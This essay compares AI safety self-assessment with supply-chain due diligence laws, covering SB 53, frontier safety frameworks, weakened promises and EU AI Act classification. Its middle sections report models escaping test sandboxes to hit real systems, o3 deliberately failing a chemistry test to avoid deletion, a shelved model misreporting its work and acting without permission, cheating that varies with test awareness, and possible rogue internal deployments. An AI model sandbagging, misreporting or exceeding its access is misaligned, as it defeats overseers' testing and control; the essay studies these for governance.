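The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, so developers may not have had to report many of these. California is reconsidering its approach before it has published the evidence the law was meant to generate. The state's first public summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027.

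The shutdown proposal is the sharpest reversal. CSIS, whose analysis ran to June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost traction after the veto of SB 1047. Five months later it was back, with the support of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed that bill. Newsom also criticised President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The same criticism applies to parts of SB 53.

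These are recommendations, and SB 53 remains in force. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step and expect California to go beyond it.

How much the proposals would leave to developers depends on what the baseline standards contain. If the standards include capability thresholds, the state would decide what level of danger is unacceptable, and independent testers could judge whether a model had reached it. But a standard could instead require every developer to test how much its models help with biological weapons without setting a threshold, which would still leave developers to decide how much help is too much.

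## What have frontier AI developers published and done under their safety frameworks?

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, but few of these would let an outsider predict what the company would do with a dangerous model. OpenAI has cancelled one release because of poor safety test results. Other releases seem to have violated the developers' own published rules. When developers revised their frameworks, they weakened existing promises about three times as often as they strengthened them, but they also added many new promises.

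### How specific the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published theirs. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 but did not publish a fuller version until August, six months after its deadline, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

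Stelling's team, from the research group SaferAI, scored companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risk, and organises its decisions. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for a full and detailed commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

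Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. None reached 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The companies did better on who decides whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

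The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that AI frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, rarely put a number on the risk a company will accept. It says the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain, partly because outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

SaferAI set a demanding standard for a young industry, so a score of 18% does not mean a company does 18% of what is necessary. But a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 54%, which suggests many low scores reflect companies' choices rather than the limits of the science. That company would score 75% for governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and other industries, but only 39% for analysing risk, where good methods may not exist yet.

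SaferAI's scores also measure promises rather than conduct. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A careful company can therefore score worse than a careless one if it puts fewer commitments in writing. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

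### OpenAI's compliance document

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written specifically to meet the new laws. It is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

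The new document follows the laws closely, borrowing much of California's definition of catastrophic risk and covering the four risks that the EU code names. But OpenAI calls its work on one of these risks, harmful manipulation, "exploratory" and sets no danger levels for it. The law may have led OpenAI to list this risk, but it did not produce a way to measure it.

The table sorts some of the document's main statements by whether someone outside the company could check them.

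| Kind of statement | Examples | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and checkable | OpenAI will publish changes and reasons within 30 days of a material update; it publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches; it holds a named security certificate (ISO 27001) | Look for the document or certificate |
| Specific but not checkable from outside | It encrypts model weights; it assesses the framework at least once a year; it records why a model's risks are acceptable and what could undermine that reasoning | Very little, unless OpenAI or a regulator releases the records |
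| General | It takes "appropriate" safety measures; it "may solicit" advice from outside experts; it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold | Very little, because almost any conduct would fit |

The statements about the most important decisions are too general to check, and most of the checkable ones are about paperwork. For example, a journalist can find out whether OpenAI published a list of changes on time, but not whether it took enough care before releasing a model.

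OpenAI's risk tiers are harder to classify. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. An outside specialist could design a test for that, but the document does not give the score that would place a model in the tier or list the safeguards that would follow. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further safeguards if its remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not define those levels.

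Some of this vagueness is understandable, because a company cannot publish every detail of its security, and test results belong in the reports on individual models. Still, the document resembles the supply chain reports that Wielga studied, which described procedures at length and their findings much more briefly.

Anthropic also has two documents. Its December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework addresses the new laws, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contains its voluntary commitments. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

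The two highest scores in the study, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, were for voluntary documents, not the ones the companies wrote for SB 53. A developer worried about penalties for breaking its framework can put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and give the state a more cautious one.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help but less safe in two ways (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps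 Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own safety tests can change what the developer does. Giving up a major product shortly before launch is expensive, and a company that tested its models only for show would have little reason to do it.

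The case is weaker evidence that the published framework made the difference. OpenAI's published tiers describe what a model can do, whereas Jain's complaints were about how this one behaved. For example, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it can, among other things, reliably evade detection. A model could mislead users about its work and still be easy to catch. OpenAI may have been applying an internal standard that outsiders cannot read.

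OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or acts without permission. This incentive would be weaker for a model that served nearly all its customers well but could help a few of them make a weapon.

### Releases that tested the rules

The clearest conflict between a framework and a release involved xAI. Its August 2025 framework required a deployed model to lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit.

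Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". It told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but this is an inference from the timing.

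The same month, OpenAI and outside analysts disagreed over whether the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but two analysts disputed this.

A campaign group tends to pick troubling cases, so these three do not show how often developers break their rules. But in each case the dispute was over what the rule covered, and the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. xAI's rule at least contained a number, so outsiders could see the conflict for themselves.

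### How the promises changed

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, promise by promise. It counted a change if it affected a promise's scope, trigger or firmness, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result.

Of 306 changes developers made to existing promises in their frameworks, 75% weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 promises that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to slightly less than half of all changes.

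Readers would have struggled to learn what had changed from the companies' published explanations of their revisions. xAI published none. The other six developers clearly identified only 36% of their changes, mentioned the general subject of another 34% without saying what had changed or in which direction, and left out the remaining 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Most of that gap comes from vague descriptions, because the companies left out both kinds of change at similar rates.

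The table gives four examples from the three leading developers.

| Revision | Earlier promise | Later version | Did the company's explanation identify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (April 2025) | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold, compared with "historical rates" and without the example | Only as part of a general claim to have "sharpened" its definitions |
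| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Pause training of a model that needs stronger security until that security is in place | Delay a highly capable model as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yes, at length |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | No |

In the next version of its safety framework, 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened ten promises and weakened six. It clearly identified eight of the ten improvements but none of the six weakened promises.

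These figures depend on many close judgements about wording. Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Zhu's conclusion that weakened promises outnumber strengthened ones held up when other AI models repeated part of the work, but agreement was lower on whether a company had clearly announced a change. Zhu has published the original texts, so companies can challenge particular examples.

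Several of the weakened promises had contained a number. In June 2026 xAI replaced its 50% limit on dishonesty with a general statement about acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues had given Anthropic 100% and the South Korean company Naver 90% for saying how often they would test their models, since both had promised to test at regular intervals and after a measured jump in computing or performance. Zhu found that both companies dropped the promise to test after such jumps in their next version, so two of the best provisions in the grading study were soon out of date.

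Companies have a reason to remove numbers that readers can check, as with the performance indicators that fewer British companies now declare. But early numbers may also have been badly chosen, and a good framework should change as testing improves. Unless a company clearly explains why it removed a number, an outsider cannot tell which reason applies.

SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but a company can explain why it changed its framework without listing every promise it altered. Zhu found no sign of improvement since the law took effect. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones, although eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for some revisions,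 but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### Anthropic's case for weaker promises

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of loosening a commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy, argued that the promise to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the people interpreting a test will know if its result could stop their company's main product while competitors carry on.

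The supply chain laws created a similar problem on a smaller scale by requiring less of companies that found no risks or remained unsure. Weakening the promise reduces the pressure on the assessor, but it also removes much of the reason to assess. Another solution is to have someone with less at stake make the judgement.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also argued that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weaker one for letting each company set its own rules, because competitors can use the same reasoning to justify lowering their standards.

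OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both take competitors' releases into account under their frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to that of models competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the others.

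### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush between launches left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and again called that culture "broken" in an NPR interview (Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

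Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

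This is one former employee's view, but Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the reports with the work behind them. OpenAI's reply is too general for an outsider to test. The essay appeared five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can stop a model that does badly in tests and still leave too little time to find problems in the others.

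### A short record

The frameworks are worded more like British and Australian modern slavery statements than like the German reports. They cover the expected topics but are often vague where a definite answer would limit the company. The developers' conduct has been more mixed. OpenAI gave up a valuable product, which is a stronger sign of change than anything in the British statements, while xAI released a model that had failed the company's own published test.

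None of this evidence is as independent as the American mine safety records, in which government inspectors supplied the facts. For example, outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra's tests mainly from OpenAI.

The laws are also so new that most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded were voluntary. Australia's largest companies wrote much better statements after four years of practice, and AI developers may improve too.

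Neither SaferAI nor Zhu graded developers' reports on individual models, where a reader would look for evidence that the developers had followed their frameworks. Evidence on whether developers keep their promises still comes from a few releases that attracted attention, rather than from a systematic check like the one Dinshaw and colleagues made in Australia.

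## How far does the comparison hold?

A developer can examine its own model much more easily than a clothing brand can a distant factory, and regulators have far fewer companies to watch in AI. But a wrong assessment is harder to detect in AI, because the worst harms have never happened and the tests used to predict them are unreliable. The comparison therefore holds better for how companies write and interpret their own rules than for whether those rules reduce harm.

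### Advantages of examining your own product

A developer can run its model as often as it likes and keep records of what it does.

Anthropic relied on such records after its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, a research group that assesses AI risks, it came across transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

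No clothing brand could search its suppliers' past in this way, so direct access makes self-assessment more reliable. But it does not guarantee a thorough search, and Anthropic noticed the gap while preparing to show its records to an outsider.

The small number of developers also makes oversight easier. Only 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas Australia's modern slavery law alone covers thousands of entities. A regulator could read every developer's report and ask follow-up questions, which should discourage careless answers. But the same few models support products in healthcare, finance and education, so one bad assessment could affect all of these sectors.

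Some of the developers' staff care strongly about the risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, describes an exercise, started by an Anthropic employee, in which testers embedded at the company looked for weaknesses. Such people make an honest search more likely, but David Robinson's complaints about OpenAI's rushed launches suggest that they may not control the release date.

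### Harms that nobody can count

Nobody can check a developer's claims about catastrophic risk against records like those of injuries in American mines, and years without a disaster are very weak evidence that the claims are correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful developer would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one a 90% chance. If a reader initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe would raise their estimate of the chance that it was careful from 50% to only 52%.

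Near misses are more common. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm, and describes it as one of several across the sector.

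Regulators could count near misses, but a developer that monitors its models closely would find more of them and might look worse than a careless rival. Without a reliable count, self-assessment is less trustworthy, because even an honest developer may never learn that its assessment was wrong. The problem is smaller for frequent harms such as AI-assisted fraud, though systematic data on these is also limited.

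### What the tests can show

Developers use tests to estimate harms they cannot count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several weaknesses in these tests, including that good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

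Some claims are also much harder to test than others. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability. But they cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model concealing one will produce the same results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that AI laws presume with the access outside testers can get, and put California's SB 53 in the category with the most serious mismatch. They recommend examining models' internal workings as well, but acknowledge that current methods are not good enough to close the gap.

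When a test is weak, a company can make an honest mistake or interpret the results in its own favour. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey whose results METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk.

METR was more favourable about the next report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. However, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. It is much easier to establish whether a factory has locked its fire exits than whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

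### Models that recognise tests

Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can distort a safety test. A model may deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, or it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then submitted wrong ones.

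AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The problem extends across companies and countries. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

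It is less clear how much this awareness changes models' behaviour. When Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour had changed.

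Another forum user, peralice (2026), tried to measure the effect in a different Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These are very tentative results from a single task.

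OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A developer therefore cannot simply assume that its models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

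Factories also prepare for audits, but a clothing brand can send an auditor unannounced. Unannounced tests are less useful when a model can recognise a test from its content. Evaluation awareness can therefore make self-assessment less reliable even when the developer sincerely wants to know the truth. Outside testers have the same problem, often with less access. A developer can at least compare tests with real use, as OpenAI did, and examine the model's internals. O'Brien wants independent testers to have access to those internals too.

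### Speed and secrecy

A description of a company's suppliers may stay roughly accurate for a year, but one of an AI model can go out of date much sooner. peralice wrote that models often carry on cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test, and four days later Fable 5.2 behaved differently. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out in November.

Rapid change in AI models makes any written assessment less reliable. The American state laws partly address this by requiring new risk summaries with each new model. Rapid change also hampers outside checks, which usually start later, so it is a reason to leave some urgent decisions with the developer.

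Developers also have better reasons for secrecy than most clothing brands. Publishing the details of a weapons test could help someone make a weapon, while a list of factories may help a competitor. Secrecy can also protect a developer's commercial position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

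Secrecy may be justified, since faster development elsewhere could itself be dangerous. But readers then have to take the most important evidence on trust, which makes a mistaken or self-serving assessment harder to expose.

### Who can contradict the company

In a supply chain, the people being harmed often know about it before the buying company does. Workers know if a manager has taken their passports, and unions and local groups can collect their accounts without the company's permission, although the workers may risk their jobs by talking. Nobody can give a similar account of an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so employees, outside researchers and users have to warn of the danger.

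Employees have the best view of a developer's tests and decisions. However, they may have signed confidentiality agreements or want to keep working in a small industry, and legal protection for whistleblowers covers only some of what they might disclose.

Outside researchers can contradict a developer, as METR did with Anthropic, but they need its cooperation to see unpublished evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's risk assessment in early 2026. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

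Users need no such permission to test a released model, and peralice did so within days. They can also repeat one another's tests on the same model, whereas a worker's complaint may apply to only one factory. But developers have more capable models that the public cannot use. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop. An outside user would have had little chance of noticing these deployments.

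AI has plenty of skilled critics, but most of them cannot examine the most dangerous systems. This makes a company's self-assessment less reliable for models it does not release than for those it does.

### Other possible comparisons

Nuclear power is a closer match for rare disasters. Its safety engineers trace the possible routes to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. They may also have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles one. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) makes eight claims and lists the limits of the argument, including that models may recognize they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

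AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that nuclear power is a poor model for AI because reactor technology changes slowly. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) cites research that partly blames the Fukushima disaster on a habit of overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" despite formal safety procedures.

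Aviation shows how a government can decide what risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Aviation software must also pass outside checks. But an aircraft has a known purpose, whereas a general-purpose model may have abilities its developer did not expect, and people may deliberately misuse them.

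In a financial audit, an outsider checks a company's own statements against shared standards. Scholars have long studied the gap between what readers expect of auditors and what auditors can verify, and a similar gap is a danger in AI. However, accounts mostly describe past transactions that leave invoices and bank records, whereas a safety assessment is a prediction.

These comparisons are better models of what a mature system might look like, but due diligence laws are more useful for studying what companies do when lawmakers give them a broad duty and let them judge their own performance. These laws also address harm to outsiders and the problem of suppliers who may hide what they are doing. Campos and colleagues list the OECD's due diligence guidance among the existing standards that AI developers could use.

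### Which findings carry over

| Finding from due diligence laws | Does it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vague reporting duties produce boilerplate | Yes | Developers' lawyers have similar reasons to avoid definite promises, and many safety frameworks are already vague |
| Direct questions produce more specific answers | Mostly | A regulator could question every developer closely, but weak tests limit what the answers can show |
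| Reports improve with practice | Partly | Developers can learn from a few competitors' reports, but new models may make a good method obsolete |
| Disclosure can change conduct when outsiders can check the facts and put pressure on the company | Partly | Investors and customers can react to published results, but nobody can count catastrophes and much of the evidence is secret |
| Companies sometimes drop risky suppliers instead of helping them improve | Only weakly | A developer can retrain its own model, or keep it for internal use, where outsiders see less |
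| Affected people can report problems that the company missed | Only weakly | They cannot report a catastrophe before it happens, so employees, researchers and users have to warn of it |
| Governments may weaken demanding duties before anyone can measure the benefits | Unclear | Developers also complain about competition, but California is proposing stricter rules |

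## Can AI providers be relied on to classify their own risks?

Many AI rules apply only to systems or models in a particular legal category. The company that would have to follow the rules is often the first to decide whether its product belongs in that category, a decision known as risk classification. If the company decides that its product doesn't belong, it avoids most of the work of complying. Because it then publishes little or nothing, outsiders may never learn that it made a decision they could question.

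### Leaving the EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others have uses that the Act lists in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment (for example, software that filters job applications). The provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must assess the system's risks and make sure that people can oversee it.

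Article 6(3) still allows a provider to conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if the system meets one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of each.

| Condition | Example from the draft |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
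| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | Flagging errors in a finished document |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions |

A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. But a system is never exempt if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability or performance at work. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. Requiring a human to approve the output does not by itself make a system exempt.

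Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down what it is for, which listed use it falls under, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, but no official has to approve the assessment before the sale.

A national regulator can overrule the provider's classification later. If the regulator has "sufficient reason" to believe that a system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system and, if it disagrees with the provider's classification, order the provider to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 80*. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. An honest mistake should lead mainly to an order to comply.

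Providers can also avoid the high-risk classification at an earlier stage, without leaving an entry in the database. Whether a system falls on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. A provider that decides its product is not meant for any listed use has no exemption to document or register. To limit this, the European Commission warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough when the company's marketing promotes a high-risk use, but enforcing this depends on someone noticing the marketing.

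### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the act. It kept the four conditions and the regulators' power to overrule providers, but postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, when the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), was last updated. Regulators formally gained the power to review exemptions in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, but they will have little to review until the classification rules apply.

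Providers that claim an exemption must still register, which the European Union calls "crucial" for public accountability. However, the omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system. The entry still gives the system's purpose and the condition claimed, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* shows. A reader can therefore learn that a company considers its hiring software a narrow procedural tool, but the entry doesn't give the company's reasons.

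The provider still has to write a full assessment for regulators, so dropping the public summary cannot have saved it much work. The loss matters more to outsiders, such as trade unions and rejected applicants. A regulator can ask for the full assessment, but it needs a reason to open an evaluation, and these outsiders now have less information they can use to give it one.

The omnibus also clarified that a system already on the market before the rules apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and that the provider can keep selling copies of it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A provider therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to treat later updates as minor.

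### One hiring tool, two honest answers

Suppose two companies sell almost identical software for sorting CVs. It copies applicants' degrees, jobs and skills into a database. If someone has worked as a team leader, it adds "management" to their skills. A recruiter can then search for "management, German, five years' experience" and see the matching CVs, ranked by how many criteria they meet.

Both companies accept that the software analyses job applications, which is a listed use. They read the draft guidelines in good faith and still disagree about the exemption.

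| Question | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| What does the software do? | It organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search, which the draft treats as exempt | It matches people to a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, which the draft treats as high-risk |
| Does the order of the results matter? | No, it only counts criteria that the recruiter chose | Yes, it is a ranking, and recruiters may never reach the bottom |
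| Does adding "management" amount to profiling? | No, it puts a job title into a standard category | Yes, it draws a conclusion about what the person can do |
| Is the system high-risk? | No | Yes |

The second provider probably has the better argument, because the European Commission says that a system which scores or ranks information is unlikely to be performing only a narrow procedural task. But the first provider can point to the draft's example of an exempt CV organiser. The draft is not entirely clear about why that system is exempt, since it describes the organiser as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks.

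The first provider can now sell its product without the cost of the high-risk duties. Managers at the second will ask their lawyers to reconsider the classification, and the more convenient reading may spread without anyone lying, much as Lauren Edelman described among American employers. A better response would be for the second provider to list results alphabetically and stop inferring skills. The rule would then have changed the product as well as the paperwork.

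Doubtful cases may be common. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 business AI systems under the proposed act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final conditions and the Commission's examples should have reduced the doubt since then. But providers, unlike appliedAI's staff, have a product to sell and therefore a financial reason to resolve doubt in their own favour.

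### Models above the computing threshold

Under the act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25, just over it.

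The provider still does the calculation, but two engineers with the same figures should get the same answer, unlike the two companies selling CV software.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. With the notification, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. The Commission then decides whether those arguments are good enough, according to the consultancy EY (2025). If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

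A provider of hiring software can leave the high-risk category on its own judgement unless a regulator intervenes, but a provider whose model is above the threshold has to persuade the Commission first. There are few enough models above the threshold for officials to read each argument properly.

The computing threshold is clear, but everyone who applies it can still misclassify a smaller model that is dangerous. The model's provider has nothing to notify under this test, and the Commission can designate the model only if it finds out about the danger.

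### Anthropic's threshold decisions

Frontier safety frameworks leave more to the company, which both sets the capability threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Anthropic made several such judgements in autumn 2026.

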